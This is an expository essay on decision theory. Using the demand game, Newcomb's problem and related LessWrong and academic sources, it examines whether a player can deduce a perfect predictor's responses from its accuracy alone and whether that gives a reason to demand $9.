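# Inferring an Agent's Responses from Its Known Predictive Accuracy

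## The demand game and the question it raises

The demand game is a bargaining game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. For example, if one player writes 4 and the other writes 3, the first gets $4 and the second gets $3. If the numbers add up to more than 10, as when both players write 6, neither gets anything.

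The game interested decision theorists because of what seems to happen when one player can foresee the other's choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a human playing against a program that can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about how the program works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human reasons that the program will foresee a 9 and write 1 in response, and so writes 9. The program does foresee the 9 and writes 1.

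Soares and Fallenstein call this result uncomfortable. The program is the better predictor but gets $1, while the human, who could never have simulated the program, gets $9, almost as if being unable to simulate it had let the human move first.

The human has role A, the player who reasons about the other's accuracy, and the program has role B, the player who predicts. At the outset, all A knows about B is that B will have foreseen whatever A writes. A concludes from this that if A writes 9, B will write 1. A has not run B's program and may never have read any of it. Can A validly deduce B's response from knowing only how well B predicts? If so, does the deduction give A a good reason to write 9?

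### Best replies and equilibria

In game theory, a player's payoff is what the player gets from an outcome. This game's payoffs are in dollars, on the assumption that each player cares only about their own dollars. A player's best reply to the other player's choice is the choice that gives the highest payoff against it.

If A writes a number m from 0 to 9, B's best reply is 10 − m. With anything higher, the sum exceeds 10 and B gets nothing, and with anything lower, B gets less than it could have. If A writes 10, B gets nothing whatever it writes, so all eleven numbers are equally good replies. This explains why the human in the story stops at 9. Against a 9, B can gain a dollar only by writing 1. Against a 10, B has no more reason to write 0 than 7, and a 7 would leave A with nothing too.

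A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other, so that neither player could gain by changing their own choice alone. If the players do not randomise, the demand game has twelve:

- Eleven are the pairs that sum to exactly 10, from (0, 10) through (5, 5) to (10, 0), with A's number first. A player who asks for more than this gets nothing, and a player who asks for less gets less.
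- The twelfth is (10, 10). Both players get nothing there, but neither can improve matters alone, because every number pays zero against a 10.

No other pair qualifies. When the sum is below 10, either player could ask for more and get it. When the sum is above 10 and one player has written less than 10, the other gets nothing and could get something by asking for less.

Both (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equilibria, and the definition gives no reason to expect one over the other. The even split (5, 5) looks natural between two similar players because it is symmetric or fair, but the equilibrium condition includes neither symmetry nor fairness. Someone who knows the rules of the game and that the players will reach an equilibrium still cannot tell who will get the larger share.

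A's reasoning seems to fill this gap by asking a different "what if" from the one in the definition. Suppose both players are about to write 5. To check for equilibrium, we hold B's 5 fixed, so A would get nothing by writing 6, because the sum would be 11. A instead supposes that if A had been going to write 6, B would have foreseen this and written 4. A is using a response function, a rule that gives the choice B would make for each choice A could make. If the rule is that B writes 10 − m when A writes m, then A gets whatever number it writes from 0 to 9, and 9 is the best of these. Most of the difficulty lies in whether A is justified in assuming that rule.

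A would be entitled to something very like it in a more familiar setting, where A writes 9, shows B the paper and leaves the room. Game theorists call choices simultaneous when neither player knows the other's choice while making their own, even if one of them writes first. Showing B the paper means the game is no longer simultaneous, and B would write 1 if B wanted money. A commenter in a 2015 forum discussion of the puzzle made this comparison and thought it left no controversy. The comparison works well for B's information, because a B who correctly foresees the 9 knows as much as a B who has seen it. The two cases are less alike for A, who watches B read the number in the public version but has only a general claim about B's accuracy in the demand game.

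### Chicken

The same 2015 discussion produced a smaller version of the game that shows which family it belongs to. Gram_Stone (2015), in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, let the players choose whole numbers from 0 to 3 and paid them only if the sum was at most 3. Count writing 1 as cooperating and writing 2 as defecting, set the other two numbers aside, and the rules give these payoffs in dollars, A's first:

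| | B writes 1 | B writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **A writes 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Gram_Stone offered this as a relative of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A commenter objected that the payoffs don't fit. In the table, a player who is certain that the other will write 2 does better to write 1 and take the dollar, whereas in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who is certain that the other will defect still does better to defect.

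The commenter suggested Chicken as the better match. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each would most like to keep going while the other swerves, and a collision is the worst outcome for both. The table has that structure, with two lopsided equilibria, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Another commenter pointed out that a driver who swerves would rather the other driver swerved too, to save face, whereas a player who writes 1 collects a dollar either way. This makes the demand game slightly different from Chicken, but it does not affect B's best replies.

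The commenter who noticed the discrepancy also recalled an older puzzle: "if you play Chicken with God, then God loses." If a driver has resolved not to swerve, an omniscient opponent knows this and has to swerve. The political scientist Steven Brams studied omniscient players in Chicken around 1980.

### Newcomb's problem and updateless decision theory

Philosophers have debated choices under prediction mostly through a different example, Newcomb's problem. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who first formulated it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). In Leslie's (1991) version, a transparent box holds a thousand dollars and an opaque box may hold a million. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice, and it has put the million in the opaque box only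 if it expected you to take that box alone.

The case for taking both boxes is that the million is already either in the opaque box or not, and either way the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The case for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so tend to end up with more money. In the LessWrong primer *Decision Theories*, a character who follows the first argument gets $1,000, and a cousin who takes only the opaque box gets the million. The two arguments can conflict even if the predictor is imperfect. If it is right nine times in ten whichever choice people make, those who take one box average $900,000 and those who take both average $101,000.

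Like the one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, A treats something the predictor does as varying with A's own choice, although the choice does not cause it. But the statement of Newcomb's problem includes the predictor's rule for filling the box, so the chooser has the response function from the start. A has to infer B's response function from B's accuracy and some assumption about what B wants, and no analysis of Newcomb's problem would reveal an error in that inference. Someone who rejects the one-boxer's reasoning can also argue that taking both boxes is better whatever the boxes contain. No similar argument is available in the demand game, because no number is best against everything B might write.

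The program in Soares and Fallenstein's story follows updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai set out on LessWrong. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm that can access its own source code and all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output. An agent that follows UDT looks for the best policy, a rule that assigns an act to each observation it might make, rather than the best act given what it has observed. It counts the consequences of that policy wherever its own algorithm is running or someone is predicting it. In Newcomb's problem the predictor's forecast depends on the policy, so an agent with a one-box policy finds a full box, and UDT favours that policy. In Soares and Fallenstein's account of the demand game, the agent foresees the human's 9 and writes 1. They argue that UDT picks the wrong policy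 here, and acknowledge that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal version of the theory. A later LessWrong post, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, argues more broadly that UDT has failed to generalise to situations with more than one agent.

### Where the puzzle came from

The demand game with a predictor seems to have first appeared in a list of five open problems in decision theory. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, wrote the list in the comments on his post *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010). He called the third problem "the stupid winner paradox". He wrote that two superintelligences dividing $10 in a demand game could presumably agree on $5 each, yet a human facing a superintelligence can demand $9, knowing that the superintelligence will predict this and be left with $1. One reader wondered whether he meant the ultimatum game, in which one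 player proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses it. He meant a game in which both players write down a sum.

In the first reply, another participant dismissed the problem, arguing that it merely stipulates that the weaker player is a rock with "$9" on it, and that it is unsurprising for a clever player to take the dollar left over. Thirteen years later, a commenter rejected this reading, arguing that the weaker player arrives at 9 by thinking about the opponent, which a rock does not do, and considered the paradox still unsolved. The later commenter seems right about what the puzzle is. If A's number didn't depend on B's abilities, A would have written 9 against a fool too, and there would be no inference to examine.

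Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to a different text, Slepnev's 2011 post *Example decision theory problem*. That post is about "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher proposed in April 2010. The demand game appears to come from the earlier list, where Slepnev had put the two problems side by side, so the mix-up is understandable. (Drescher, commenting on the 2011 post, gave some of the credit to earlier discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma by Wei Dai and others.) In Drescher's variant, the chooser has enough computing power to work out what the predictor did. The chooser then regards the contents of the boxes as settled and takes both. The predictor can foresee this without matching the chooser's computing power, and leaves the opaque box empty.

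In both puzzles, one player simulates the other, takes the result as given, makes the best reply to it, and does worse than a less capable player might have. That player is the chooser in Drescher's problem and the predictor in the demand game. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post that treats Drescher's problem formally, places it in a class of problems where extra computing power appears to hurt the agent that has it.

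Gram_Stone's post of December 2015 replaced the human and the UDT agent with players called A and B. B predicts with perfect accuracy, and A knows this. One objector argued that if A correctly works out that B will write 1, then A is also predicting B perfectly, so there is no contrast between a player who can predict and one who cannot. Gram_Stone answered that A has no general ability to predict anybody. A deduces from B's known accuracy that B will cooperate if A defects, much as one might work out how a program must behave without running it. A could not make this deduction about an opponent who predicted poorly enough.

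## From accurate prediction to a predicted response: the premises

In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gram_Stone gives A one fact about B, that B predicts with perfect accuracy, and has A conclude that B will give way. But the fact is about what B expects, while the conclusion is about what B writes. A needs further premises to get from one to the other. For the full demand game, the argument is:

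1. For every number m that A might write, if A writes m, B has predicted m.
2. B makes its best reply to whatever it has predicted.
3. A knows B's payoffs, and B's best reply is unique.
4. No earlier plan binds B.

Therefore, for each m from 0 to 9, if A writes m, B writes 10 − m.

A can deduce B's response to each number separately. If A writes 7, for example, B has predicted 7, and B writes 3 because that is its only best reply. Repeating these steps for every number from 0 to 9 gives B's response function, r(m) = 10 − m, except for its value at 10.

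Premise 4 is strictly redundant, because a B that makes its best reply to every prediction can't also be committed to a plan that requires a different reply. I list it separately because A rarely has direct evidence for premise 2. A usually infers that premise from something weaker, such as B's wanting money, and a B that wants money may still have committed itself to such a plan before the game.

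*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) describes reasoning like A's by comparing two economic models. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses its output while treating its rival's output as fixed. In Stackelberg competition, one firm moves first and takes account of how the other will react. The paper considers players who apply Stackelberg reasoning even to the other player's earlier moves, by asking how that player would have reacted to anticipating the move they are about to make. If B writes first, r(m) is a reaction function of this kind. It describes what B would have foreseen and done, without implying any causal influence on the past.

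### What accuracy leaves open

Premise 1 is the only premise about prediction, and it concerns only B's beliefs. A copycat B would foresee A's number and write the same one. If A writes 9, B writes 9 and neither player gets anything. Against this B, the best A can do is write 5. Yet the copycat predicts exactly as well as a B that responds to a 9 by writing 1.

Perfect prediction is compatible with any rule B might use to choose a reply based on its prediction. B could predict any of 11 numbers and make any of 11 replies to each, so there are 11¹¹ possible rules, or about 285 billion. The other premises rule out all but 11 of these, which differ only in what B writes if A writes 10.

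Assuming that B is rational does not help much either if A has no reason to think that B predicts well. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) studies players who believe that if they changed their own choice, the other player might change too. In its opening example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a much larger amount p. Each firm thinks that its decision to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would sue in return if it found out. If pε is greater than r, neither sues. With r = 1, p = 100 and ε = 0.05, a firm that sued would expect to lose 4 overall.

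A is a translucent player in this sense, because A believes that B would write 5 rather than 1 if A switched from 9 to 5. Halpern and Pass's framework can represent that belief, but A still needs a reason to hold it. Their main result concerns players who are rational, who believe that the others would remain rational even if they themselves switched, who believe that the others believe this too, and so on. These assumptions rule out a choice only if its best possible payoff is less than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. This test is then repeated on the choices that remain.

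The test eliminates no numbers in the demand game. Every number A could write has a worst case of zero, because B might write 10 (and writing 0 yields zero whatever B writes). No number has a best case below zero, so all eleven remain, and the same holds for B. Shared belief in rationality therefore leaves every pair of numbers possible, including (9, 9). A needs premise 1 to connect B's reply to A's own number.

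### Cases that break the other premises

Premise 2 must hold for every number A might write, including those A will not write. Suppose B is a program that makes its best reply to every prediction from 0 to 8, but has a bug that makes it write 10 whenever it predicts 9. If everyone so far has written 8 or less, B has made its best reply in every game, but an A who writes 9 still gets nothing.

Halpern and Pass's condition that the others would remain rational after a switch is meant to cover such cases. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019), a paper on extending quantum theory, describes a similar pair of assumptions that Dupuy proposed for games. The first is that predictions of a rational agent's decision are correct in all possible worlds, and the second is that agents are rational in all possible worlds. The program with the bug satisfies the first but violates the second.

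If A misjudges what B wants, A can mispredict B even when B always makes its best reply. One commenter on Gram_Stone's post imagined a God who likes to punish defectors. Another replied that if God dislikes the other player's success enough, the dollar God receives is not God's real payoff, and the players are in a different game.

B needs only a little spite to wreck the bargain. Suppose B values an outcome at its own dollars minus k times A's dollars. Letting A have $9 is then worth 1 − 9k to B, and wrecking the bargain is worth 0. B therefore wrecks it if k is greater than 1/9, that is, if B minds each dollar A gets as much as losing a little over 11 cents. B can do this with any number from 2 to 10. If A knew that k was 1/2, A could redo the argument with the right payoffs and find that 6 is the most B will allow. The original inference fails because A didn't know about B's spite.

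A could also misjudge B even if B has no interest in A's winnings. Suppose B needs $3 for a bus home and has no use for a smaller amount. B writes 3 if A writes 7, but if A writes 8 or 9, no reply gets B anything it values, so A cannot deduce what B will write.

An ordinary, money-seeking B presents the same difficulty when A writes 10. If B then picks one of the eleven numbers at random, A collects only when B picks 0, so writing 10 earns A about 91 cents on average. To prefer writing 10 to a certain $9, A would have to be more than 90 per cent confident that B would write 0. The stopping point depends on the size of the steps, so if players could write amounts in cents, the same argument would take A to $9.99.

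Fourny and colleagues avoid ties by assuming that no player is indifferent between two outcomes, though they note that this assumption can sometimes be relaxed. The demand game does not satisfy it, because every failed bargain pays both players zero. A needs only the weaker condition in premise 3, that B has a single best reply to the number in question. B's worse replies can tie with one another. Even a tie for best would be harmless if every tied reply left A with the same payoff, as when a spiteful B can make the bargain fail in nine different ways.

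Premise 4 fails if, for example, B has left irrevocable instructions with a lawyer to enter a 5 on its behalf. B may foresee A's 9 perfectly and wish it could write 1, but the lawyer will still enter 5 and both players will get nothing. B might have chosen 5 by predicting what A would write if B had left such instructions. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that decision theory blends into game theory whenever predictors make counterfactual predictions. A's deduction fails if B has bound itself without A's knowledge, whether or not B could benefit from doing so.

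### Three senses of "perfect predictor"

Premise 1 also needs care, because someone who calls B a perfect predictor could mean any of the following:

- *A flawless record.* Every prediction B has made so far has been right.
- *Accuracy given each option.* For every number m, the probability that B has predicted m, given that A writes m, is 1.
- *Tracking.* If A had been going to write a different number, B would have predicted that number instead.

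Suppose B predicts 9 every time without looking at its opponent, and so always writes 1. Its record against people who write 9 is perfect, but we can't infer from that record what B would do if A wrote 5. According to the argument, B would write 5, but this B would still predict 9 and write 1.

The mistake doesn't cost A any money here, since A gets $5 by writing 5 in either case and can still get $9 by writing 9. But A can lose money if B always predicts 5. B's record among people who ask for an even split would be just as good, but if A trusts that record and writes 9, A gets nothing, because B has written 5.

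High accuracy given each option is a stricter requirement than high overall accuracy. Suppose that 990 people out of 1,000 write 5 and the other ten write 9. If B always predicts 5, it is right 99 per cent of the time but wrong about every person who writes 9. In the discussion of his post, Gram_Stone used the probability that the opponent predicts defection given that A defects, which is more useful than overall accuracy to an A who is thinking of defecting.

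Conditional accuracy can still be undefined for some acts. If A is certain to write 9, A's writing 5 has probability zero, so the probability that B has predicted 5 given that A writes 5 is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein raise this problem for evidential decision theory, which evaluates each act by what an agent should expect given that it performs the act.

Certainty that B is right is not enough to infer how B would respond to each number A could write. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2014) considers a predictor that is infallible in the sense that it is certainly actually correct. He argues that it is irrational to think this makes a difference in Newcomb's problem, and attributes the contrary intuition to a well-documented cognitive illusion. In the demand game, if B is certain to be right, then B is accurate given every number that A has some chance of writing. But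 if A is certain to write 9, a B that always predicts 9 is also certain to be right, and as we have seen, that tells us little about how B would respond to any other number.

B can even be accurate given each option without tracking A's choice. Imagine two schools that teach the demand game. Everyone from the first writes 9, and everyone from the second writes 5. B looks up which school its opponent attended and predicts accordingly, so it has been right about everyone who wrote 9 and everyone who wrote 5. Suppose A went to the first school but may write 5. If A wrote 5, A's school would be the same, so B would still have predicted 9 and written 1.

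Tracking rules this out, because it requires that the prediction would also have been correct if the outcome had been different. Fourny and colleagues include tracking in what they mean by perfect prediction, and they use the distinction between being correct and tracking to explain the disagreement over Newcomb's problem. On their account, someone who takes both boxes may accept that the prediction is correct but thinks it would have stayed the same, and so been wrong, if they had chosen differently. Someone who takes one box thinks the predictor would have foreseen the other choice too.

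Which sense premise 1 requires depends on how we read "if A writes m". One reading is the logician's material conditional, which is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose A is going to write 9. Then "if A writes 5, B has predicted 5" is true in this sense even of the B that always predicts 9, and so is "if A writes 5, B has predicted 2". Premise 1 would be nearly useless on this reading, because it would hold for every number A doesn't write, however B makes its predictions.

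Soares and Fallenstein show how this reading can mislead a formal decision procedure. In their example, High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and a program always outputs Low. The procedure looks for the best option by searching for proofs of statements such as "if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3". This statement is provable because the program provably never outputs Med, so the procedure may recommend Med as the best option. An A who compared numbers in this way could "prove" that writing 2 would bring in $10.

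A therefore needs tracking to conclude that B *would* write 5 if A were to write 5. If A can assume only that B is accurate given each option, A can conclude that learning that A had written 5 would be excellent evidence that B had written 5. Decision theorists disagree about whether such evidence is enough to guide a choice. Without further assumptions, a flawless record establishes neither conclusion.

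### The game with numbers from 0 to 3

All of this is easier to see in Gram_Stone's smaller game. With the numbers 0 and 3 put back in, the payoffs in dollars are as follows, A's first:

| | B writes 0 | B writes 1 | B writes 2 | B writes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A writes 0** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A writes 1** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A writes 2** | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
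| **A writes 3** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If B has predicted A's number m, B knows which row it is in and picks the column where its own payoff is highest. That column is 3 in the top row, 2 in the next and 1 in the third. So B writes 3 − m if A writes 0, 1 or 2, and of these A does best with 2. In the bottom row B gets zero whatever it writes, so A cannot deduce what B will write. The premises therefore leave four of the 4⁴ = 256 possible response functions.

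Gram_Stone's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma kept only the numbers 1 and 2. This removes the bottom row, so every move A can make in the two-by-two version has a unique best reply. The comparison therefore leaves out the exception at the top of A's range, and A needs that exception to explain why the demands stop where they do.

The table below lists five versions of B and the premise each violates. The spiteful B values an outcome at its own dollars minus A's dollars.

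| Version of B | Premise violated | If A writes 1 | If A writes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts A and maximises its own dollars | None | B writes 2, A gets $1 | B writes 1, A gets $2 |
| Always predicts 1 | 1 | B writes 2, A gets $1 | B writes 2, A gets $0 |
| Copies A's number | 2 | B writes 1, A gets $1 | B writes 2, A gets $0 |
| Spiteful | 3 | B writes 2, A gets $1 | B writes 2 or 3, A gets $0 |
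| Committed in advance to 2 | 4 | B writes 2, A gets $1 | B writes 2, A gets $0 |

Suppose A has only watched B play against people who write 1. All five versions predict those people perfectly. A can identify the copycat because it writes 1, but the other four all write 2, so A cannot tell them apart, and only one of them would let A have $2.

### How A could know

The human in Soares and Fallenstein's story relies on a rumour that a program is "a very powerful predictor". The rumour could have started with someone who had read the program's code, or with someone who had seen it win a few games. Even a reliable informant vouches only for the kind of accuracy they had in mind, and "very powerful" doesn't specify which kind.

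The program can in fact simulate the human completely. If its prediction comes from such a simulation, it has tracking, because an accurate simulation of a human who was going to write 5 would also write 5. So the human may be right about the program, but on rather poor grounds. The rumour also doesn't cover the program's goals or any commitments it has made, so the human needs another source for the other premises.

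A track record is better evidence, and the original presentation of Newcomb's problem uses one. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks you to imagine a being that has often predicted your choices correctly and has never, as far as you know, been wrong about them. It has also often been right about other people, many of them similar to you, in the situation you now face. You are supposed to conclude that its prediction about you is almost certainly right.

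In the demand game, A would want to know what those other people wrote. If B made a thousand correct predictions but only ten were about people who wrote 9, A has only ten relevant cases. A predictor that was wrong about such people one time in four would still get all ten right about 6 per cent of the time. If nobody wrote 9, the record contains no direct test of B's accuracy about people who do.

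A larger and more varied record could establish accuracy given each option, but A would still have to judge how B achieved it. *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test*, a forum post, describes two reactions to a predictor with a thousand successes. One person still argues that the contents of the box are already settled. The other takes the record as evidence that something beyond ordinary psychology is at work, and adapts to it even without understanding the mechanism. Both accept the record, but they disagree about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

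An experiment would be more informative than a longer record. In the example of the two schools, A could persuade some students from the school that teaches 9 to write 5 instead, before B makes its predictions. If B consults only school registers, it will get these students wrong. If it gets them right, that is evidence that B responds to what people are going to write, and A has a much better case for tracking. A could test premise 2 at the same time by recording what B writes as well as what it predicts.

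Reading B's code could settle more of the argument at once. If A can show that B bases its prediction on a faithful copy of A, tracking follows without any record. The code also includes the step from prediction to reply, so A could check whether B makes its best reply and whether the code contains a fixed commitment. A might not need to know B's payoffs, because that step determines what B writes for each prediction, and A can learn this without running the program.

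But A may be unable to prove that B's method of prediction is sound. In the formal models of Drescher's problem discussed under *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the chooser's formal system cannot prove that the predictor's is consistent. Anything can be proved in an inconsistent system, so if B relied on one, it could find a proof that A will write 5 when A is going to write 9. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the consistency of a stronger system that includes it. If B reasons in such a stronger system, A has to partly assume that B is accurate, even after reading all of B's code.

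## Whether the deduction gives A a reason to demand more

Suppose A's premises hold, and A concludes that if A writes m, B writes 10 − m. Whether A should therefore write 9 depends on what kind of conditional this is. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, gives an example of a true conditional that would mislead anyone who used it to choose. He imagines he has won two prizes, worth $58 and $67, and can collect the money only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test, where the options run from $110 to $130 in steps of $5. He is slow at arithmetic but always gets the right answer. So before doing the sum, he can correctly think that if he concludes the total is $130, he will get $130.

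A would rather have $130 than $125, but he would be foolish to mark $130 for that reason. The total is $125, so he would get nothing if he marked $130. Gibbard calls the harmless conditional epistemic because it concerns what A should believe on learning which answer he will give. To justify marking $130, A would need a subjunctive conditional about what would happen if he marked it, and that conditional is false.

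A's conditional can be read in the same two ways. The table below shows how much A wins by writing each of three possible numbers, depending on what B has foreseen.

| B has foreseen | B has written | A writes 1 | A writes 5 | A writes 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | 5 | $1 | $5 | $0 |
| 9 | 1 | $1 | $5 | $9 |

On the evidential reading, A compares the diagonal entries, $1, $5 and $9, and writes 9. On the causal reading, A compares the entries within a row, where the best choice is the number B has foreseen. In the middle row, writing 9 earns nothing. The logical reading also has A compare the diagonal entries, but for a different reason.

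### The evidential reading

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) expresses the quantity that evidential decision theory maximises as a conditional expectation. In the demand game, this is E(U | m), A's expected winnings U given that A writes m. If B is accurate given each option, E(U | m) = m for every m from 0 to 9, so A writes 9. A does not need to know how B achieves its accuracy.

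Gibbard's test looks like a counterexample to this way of choosing, because before Gibbard does the sum, his expected winnings given that he marks $130 are $130. An evidential decision theorist can reply that he should do the sum first, after which marking $130 would only be evidence of a slip of the pen. But A has no such sum to do. As long as A cannot simulate B, its only evidence about B's number is the number it is going to write itself.

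Causal decision theorists have a more general objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that people deciding how to act should consider what an act would cause and ignore what it is merely a sign of. Writing 9 is an excellent sign that B has written 1, but it doesn't cause B to write 1.

Even evidential reasoning may not lead A to write 9. Some of its defenders argue that thoughtful people can break the evidential link between their acts and the state of the world by examining their own beliefs and desires. Suppose B predicted A's number from A's inclinations, and A notices an inclination to write 5. A now has the evidence that B used, so writing 9 would reveal nothing more about B's number. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that this works for some processes of deliberation, although he calls his proposal modest. Self-examination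 wouldn't break the link if B had foreseen A's whole deliberation, including any final change of mind.

### The causal reading

Causal decision theorists hold fixed whatever A's act cannot influence. In Sjölander's formulation, a model has one equation for each variable. To find out what would happen if someone acted differently, we delete the equation for the act and put the new act in its place. The demand game needs only a few equations. Suppose A comes to the game with an inclination d, a number from 0 to 9, and B has already read it:

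- A's number is m = d.
- B's number is n = 10 − d.
- A's payoff is m if m + n is at most 10, and otherwise 0.

To find what an A with d = 5 would get by writing 9, we delete the first equation and set m to 9. The equation for B's number doesn't contain m, so B's number is still 5, the sum is 14, and A gets nothing. B tracks A perfectly in this model, in the sense that B's number would have been different if A's inclination had been different. But the intervention changes A's act without changing A's inclination.

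The gap between the two expectations can be very large. Suppose that of 1,000 players, 990 are inclined to write 5 and ten are inclined to write 9. Those ten get $9 each when they write 9. If someone made all 1,000 write 9 after B had read their inclinations, they would average 9 cents.

If A doesn't know its own inclination, the value of writing m is m times the probability that B has written 10 − m or less. Suppose A thinks it 60 per cent likely that it will write 5 and 40 per cent likely that it will write 9. B has then written 5 or 1 with those probabilities. Writing 5 is worth $5, because A gets the $5 in both cases, and writing 9 is worth $3.60. Writing 9 is the better choice only if A already thinks it more than 5/9 likely (about 56 per cent) that it will write 9.

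*More decision theory stuff* (Pruss 2025) describes a simpler case with the same circularity. A nearly perfect predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects you to choose. You have evidence that you are 75 per cent likely to choose the first box, perhaps because people like you usually do. The money is therefore probably in the first box. That box is worth roughly $75 to you and the second roughly $25, so causal decision theory supports taking the first. If the evidence had pointed to the second box, the same reasoning would have supported taking the second.

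### Demands that support themselves

An A who fully expects to write 5 should expect B to have written 5. Switching to 9 would then pay nothing, and writing less than 5 would pay less, so A has no reason to change. The same is true of an A who expects to write 2 or 9. Philosophers call a choice ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who is sure of making it. The idea is associated with Richard Jeffrey, and Gibbard calls such strategies self-ratifying.

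Every number from 1 to 9 passes this test outright. The number 0 passes only weakly, because if A expects to write 0, it expects B to have written 10, and then A gets the same amount whatever it writes. Whether 10 passes depends on what B does when it has nothing to gain. If B would pick a number at random and A expected to write 10, A would do better to switch to 5 or 6, either of which would earn it about $2.73 on average instead of 91 cents.

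The nine numbers are A's demands in the Nash equilibria from (1, 9) to (9, 1). So on the causal reading, A's deduction does not narrow the choice among these equilibria. A can deduce which number B will have written if A is right about what A will do, but A has to get that expectation from somewhere else.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco calls this feature of causal decision theory "decision dependence", meaning that an agent's best option can depend on what the agent expects to do. She argues that it follows naturally from the theory's central equation and a standard rule for revising probabilities. In the demand game, decision dependence can make a tentative leaning permanent. If A leans towards writing 5, that option looks best, so A becomes surer of writing it and has even less reason to write 9. The same process leads A to write 9 if A's initial leaning towards 9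 is strong enough.

Causal decision theory is much more decisive in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends taking both boxes because doing so pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor has done. The same is true in a two-person case from *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026). Alice and Sue have each authorised a payment of $1 million to the other, and each must decide separately whether to cancel her payment and gain $1,000 for herself. Neither can affect the other's choice, and each gets $1,000 more by cancelling whatever the other does, so causal decision theory recommends that both cancel, regardless of what they expect themselves to choose.

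This also weakens the familiar complaint that people who follow causal decision theory end up poorer. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) argues that the complaint shows little even in Newcomb's problem, because for almost any two theories someone can devise cases in which one does better on average than the other. The complaint is weaker still in the demand game, where causal decision theory permits the most profitable choice, though it permits others too. A causal reasoner who expects to write 9 collects the same $9 as an evidential one.

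Game theorists build the causal reading into their usual definition of a best reply. *Translucent Players* (2016) makes this explicit by attaching two strategies to each of a player's beliefs, the one the player intends and the one the player switches to. On the usual definition, the switch leaves the belief unchanged. Halpern and Pass consider limiting how far such beliefs may move, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with no overlap. If they allow no movement, they recover the standard results about rational play. To compare a 5 with a 9 along the diagonal, A has to move a distance of 1, from certainty that B has written 5 to certainty that B has written 1.

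One can reject the usual definition without believing that A's pen affects the past. Fourny (2017) considers the mainstream idea of free choice, which he finds at the core of Nash's theory, a strong one. He uses a weaker one, that a player could have acted otherwise, which is compatible with the player's being predictable. If A's freedom requires only this, A need not assume that B's number would be the same whatever A chose.

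### The logical reading

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) argues that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would be best. It compares the agent and its predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both add 6288 and 1048, both display 7336. Neither causes the other's answer, but it would be a mistake to imagine one giving a different total while the other stayed the same.

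A predictor with an accurate model of A is like the other calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares call two physical systems subjunctively dependent on a function if both compute it. So A reasons that if its own procedure produced a 9, B's model of the procedure would too, and B would write 1. If the procedure produced a 5, B would write 5. A therefore writes 9. A would also write 9 under updateless decision theory, for a similar reason.

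In the small model above, the causal theorist changes m and leaves B's prediction unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares would change the output of A's procedure everywhere it occurs, including inside B's prediction. Their approach gives the same verdict as the evidential reading in the demand game, but the verdicts differ if B predicts more crudely.

In the example of the two schools, all pupils of the first write 9, all pupils of the second write 5, and B predicts by looking up A's school. If A has forgotten which school it attended and thinks either equally likely, writing 9 would be evidence that it went to the first school and that B has written 1, so an evidential A expects $9 from writing 9. On the logical reading, A's chances of having attended each school are the same whatever it writes, because looking up a school doesn't involve computing A's decision. Writing 9 then has an expected payoff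 of $4.50 and writing 5 has a payoff of $5, so A writes 5.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes a similar distinction, using the example of a predictor that bases its predictions only on nationality. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and nobody's choice of boxes can change their nationality, the agent the post recommends takes both boxes.

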